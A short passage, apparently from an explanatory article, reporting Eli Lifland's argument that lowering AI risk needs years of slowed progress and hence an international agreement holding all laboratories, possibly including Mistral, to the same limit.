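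Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore take the lead, so he wants the US to pause and negotiate an international agreement. If an agreement held every laboratory to the same limit for years, several, possibly including Mistral, would probably reach it, and none of them could get ahead of the others.
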